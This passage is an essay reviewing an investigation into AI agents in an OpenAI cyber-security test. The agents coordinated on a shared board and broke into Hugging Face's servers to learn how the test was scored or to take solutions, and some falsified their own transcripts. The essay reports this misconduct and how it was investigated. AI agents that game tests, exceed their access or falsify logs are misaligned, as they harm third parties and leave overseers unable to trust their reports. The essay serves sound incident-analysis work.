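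They also needed the transcripts of the agents that wrote the messages. At first, OpenAI gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how complete this set was, they picked messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. For 15 messages about the attack, they found only three of these transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

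For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. It selected these with a simpler rule, taking ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July whose text contained the board's address and the "zz" prefix. The team then traced another 100 random messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
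| Did not find the agent | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages. One failure in 100 is also compatible with a true figure of about 95%, but the improvement is very large either way. Anyone with two overlapping records can use this check, although it can't detect activity missing from both.

Even if every transcript in the first set was accurate, the set would have been a poor basis for a narrative, because searching for signs of the intrusion favours agents that broke into systems over those that planned, asked questions or assigned work.

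### Turning messages into events

Individual messages were hard to understand. This was the first one on the main board:

```
zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA
```

The transcript of the agent that wrote the message shows what it meant. The agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, had decided that its task was impossible because the program discarded the output of the flawed part ("no consumer"), and it was asking whether anyone had an idea. For their first two visits, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE" in later messages meant a phase of one of the agents' joint projects. They learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. A language model could have written a fluent but wrong account of "phase one" from the same messages.

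The team classified the messages twice, first by form, using simple text patterns. Of about 70,700 messages that fitted a category, 53% shared information or ideas and 27% were questions or requests. The rest were results, coordination and automatic logs. Nearly 82,000 other entries fitted no category, and most of these seem to have been stray pieces of files. The patterns mostly matched the start of a message, so anything starting with "ANSWER" counted as information-sharing, whatever it contained.

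The second pass sorted messages by project. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read each section of each transcript and picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. It summarised each one using the surrounding text. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then assigned the messages to 56 types of work. The pass produced about 110,000 messages, more than the board contained, partly because it included messages that agents had tried and failed to post. The researchers merged the types into broader groups and combined two kinds of attempt to fool the test because the model couldn't reliably tell them apart.

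### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so nobody could tell whether an agent had joined the attack before or after reading a particular message.

The team found moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking its computer's clock. They estimated the times in between as if the entries were evenly spaced. If an agent's 100th entry shows 14:00 and its 160th shows 14:30, the 120th is estimated at 14:10 because it is a third of the way between them. The estimate will be wrong if one of those entries took twenty minutes and the others took seconds.

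To test the method, they hid each known time and estimated it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. This test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to come in clusters, so a hidden one usually has close neighbours. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the method's estimates were within a few minutes of these.

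The results fit OpenAI's table of events fairly well. Wijk and colleagues put the discovery of the credentials at around 9:40 on 10 July and the first commands that agents ran on Hugging Face's servers at around 16:00 the next day. OpenAI's times are 9:41 and 16:07. The two accounts are not fully independent, since Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the other two timelines.

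### Readers that the investigators did not trust

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, one person working full time would need roughly 30 years to read 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. Like Hugging Face, the investigators first ran into safety filters, which OpenAI then switched off for them.

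They relied mainly on 12 searches, each for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or considering whether to alert a human. In each search, the model read every section of every transcript and listed relevant entries, with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. People then read selected passages, mostly ones the agents had pointed out.

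Wijk and colleagues call these readers "often-unreliable" and give three reasons for concern:

- *Mistakes.* One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- *Bias.* The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its account of one plainly deceptive act didn't make clear that the act was deceptive. The researchers worry that their report may be too charitable to the agents, or may exaggerate how well they worked together.
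- *Deception.* GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

Spot checks don't help much with the second problem if the same model chooses the passages to check. Having a second model from a different developer read the transcripts would have helped guard against both bias and deception. OpenAI might not have wanted to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did.

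The investigators believe a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also think such an investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI readers. Both claims seem right, and together they are a good reason to allow more time for checking.

### The other stated limitations

| Limitation | What Wijk and colleagues report |
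|---|---|
| Messages sent elsewhere | OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages sent through that service. A few agents also used other services. |
| Gaps in transcripts | Most transcripts lack a little activity, and some end early. The set covers a bit over 90% of activity on the board. |
| Possible changes to the board | They saw no agent succeed in editing or deleting a message, but can't rule it out. |
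| Unrepeated analyses | Some findings come from the first two visits, and they did not rerun them on the full set. |
| Hasty checks | They didn't have time to inspect some of the text patterns and classifications closely. |
| Access | They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. |
| Scope | They did not study how training produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. |
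| OpenAI's influence | OpenAI could remove non-public information. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some of their decisions about wording. |

They stand by their conclusions despite the last of these, and there was no payment beyond the credits. Still, the company under investigation set the dates and could edit the text.

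OpenAI's redactions also changed how the report presents the agents' reasoning. The private version quoted more than 100 passages, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The authors paraphrased other passages in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part they weren't sure they had understood. They left out one passage because even a paraphrase would have seemed too precise.

Other writers could usefully copy these brackets, which show at a glance whether the words are the agent's own. But the paraphrases can make an agent sound more deliberate than it was, because they are mostly complete sentences, while the original reasoning is full of clipped phrases such as "Need decide". Outside readers also can't follow an evidence pointer to a transcript they aren't allowed to see.

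### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the agent wanted to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge on its own". Hugging Face presented this as an inference, and it was a sensible one because the agents took private files from CyberGym, a similar test. But an agent might take such files either to find answers or to learn how the test is scored, and a list of its actions would look the same in either case.

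Wijk and colleagues, who could read the reasoning, conclude that the agents' main goal was to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed. Three kinds of evidence support this conclusion.

The best evidence is the order of events. To pass a task, an agent submits a "flag", a piece of data that it should be able to get only by breaking into the program. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out the flags without breaking in, so they already had the answers. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. What they lacked was information about the scorer. (They were mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. They could have passed by submitting the flags.)

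The second kind of evidence is what the agents wrote. An AI reader tagged the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
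| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two figures are too close to be conclusive. When the reader had to choose one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not inspect these tags carefully, and an agent could also have learned about the scorer from records of other runs. The tags also reflect only the reasons the agents stated.

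Finally, many agents were already sure that their tasks had no proper solution, and OpenAI's figures support this. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that thought no solution existed had little reason to steal one.

OpenAI's report, published the same day, still gives the older explanation, that the attack was an attempt to find or steal solutions. The explanation changed between accounts, as authors gained access to different records. Wijk and colleagues do not describe a change in their own view.

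Both explanations are also tidier than the evidence. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and joined in the hope of finding something useful. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that other agents' logs "could have novel exploration". A fair summary for a general reader might be:

The agents were trying to pass a test that many thought they could not pass honestly. Most seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored, and many also looked for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Some had no definite plan.

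This account is less satisfying than one that gives a single motive, but the writer can cite evidence for each sentence, and the word "seem" marks uncertainty about the part that rests on the agents' stated reasons.

### When the transcript itself is false

Agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. Even a line that software writes is good evidence only if the agent can't interfere with what the software records. Investigators should therefore treat a transcript as strong evidence that still needs checking.

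The false entries the team found were small, obvious tests, so they probably don't affect the main story. The team thinks the true share of false entries is somewhat higher, because its search missed at least one known case and better falsifications would be harder to find. An earlier, more general search for deception had missed the problem.

OpenAI's report seems to conflict with this finding. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received, but neither report establishes whether they are.

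The best protection is a second record that the agent had no chance to change. OpenAI used such a record to connect its agents to the attack without relying on anything they had written about themselves. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

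### What to keep for an inquiry

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, recommends that developers and the companies that deploy agents retain three kinds of information and give them to investigators on request: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Public incident reports usually lack the most useful material, such as prompts and chains of thought, because it can be sensitive.

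The activity logs used in the July investigation included the agents' reasoning, which provided much of the support for the scorer explanation. But the logs lacked the time of each action, and OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't recover those times with the time and computing power available. Recording them from the start would have taken almost no extra work.

Access to the system was the weakest part. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model, which was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just taken part in an attack. But this meant the investigators couldn't rerun it to test, for example, whether agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if they had known that the scorer didn't read transcripts. A developer could keep such a model locked away but let investigators run it in an isolated copy of the test.

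The most important tool was the shared internal service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. Its stored entries became the main record of how the agents worked together, although it wasn't designed for that. When OpenAI replaced the service on 6 July after an earlier break-in, the replacement started without the old messages. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old storage, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the change. An organisation should copy a damaged system's records before repairing it and tell investigators that the copy exists.
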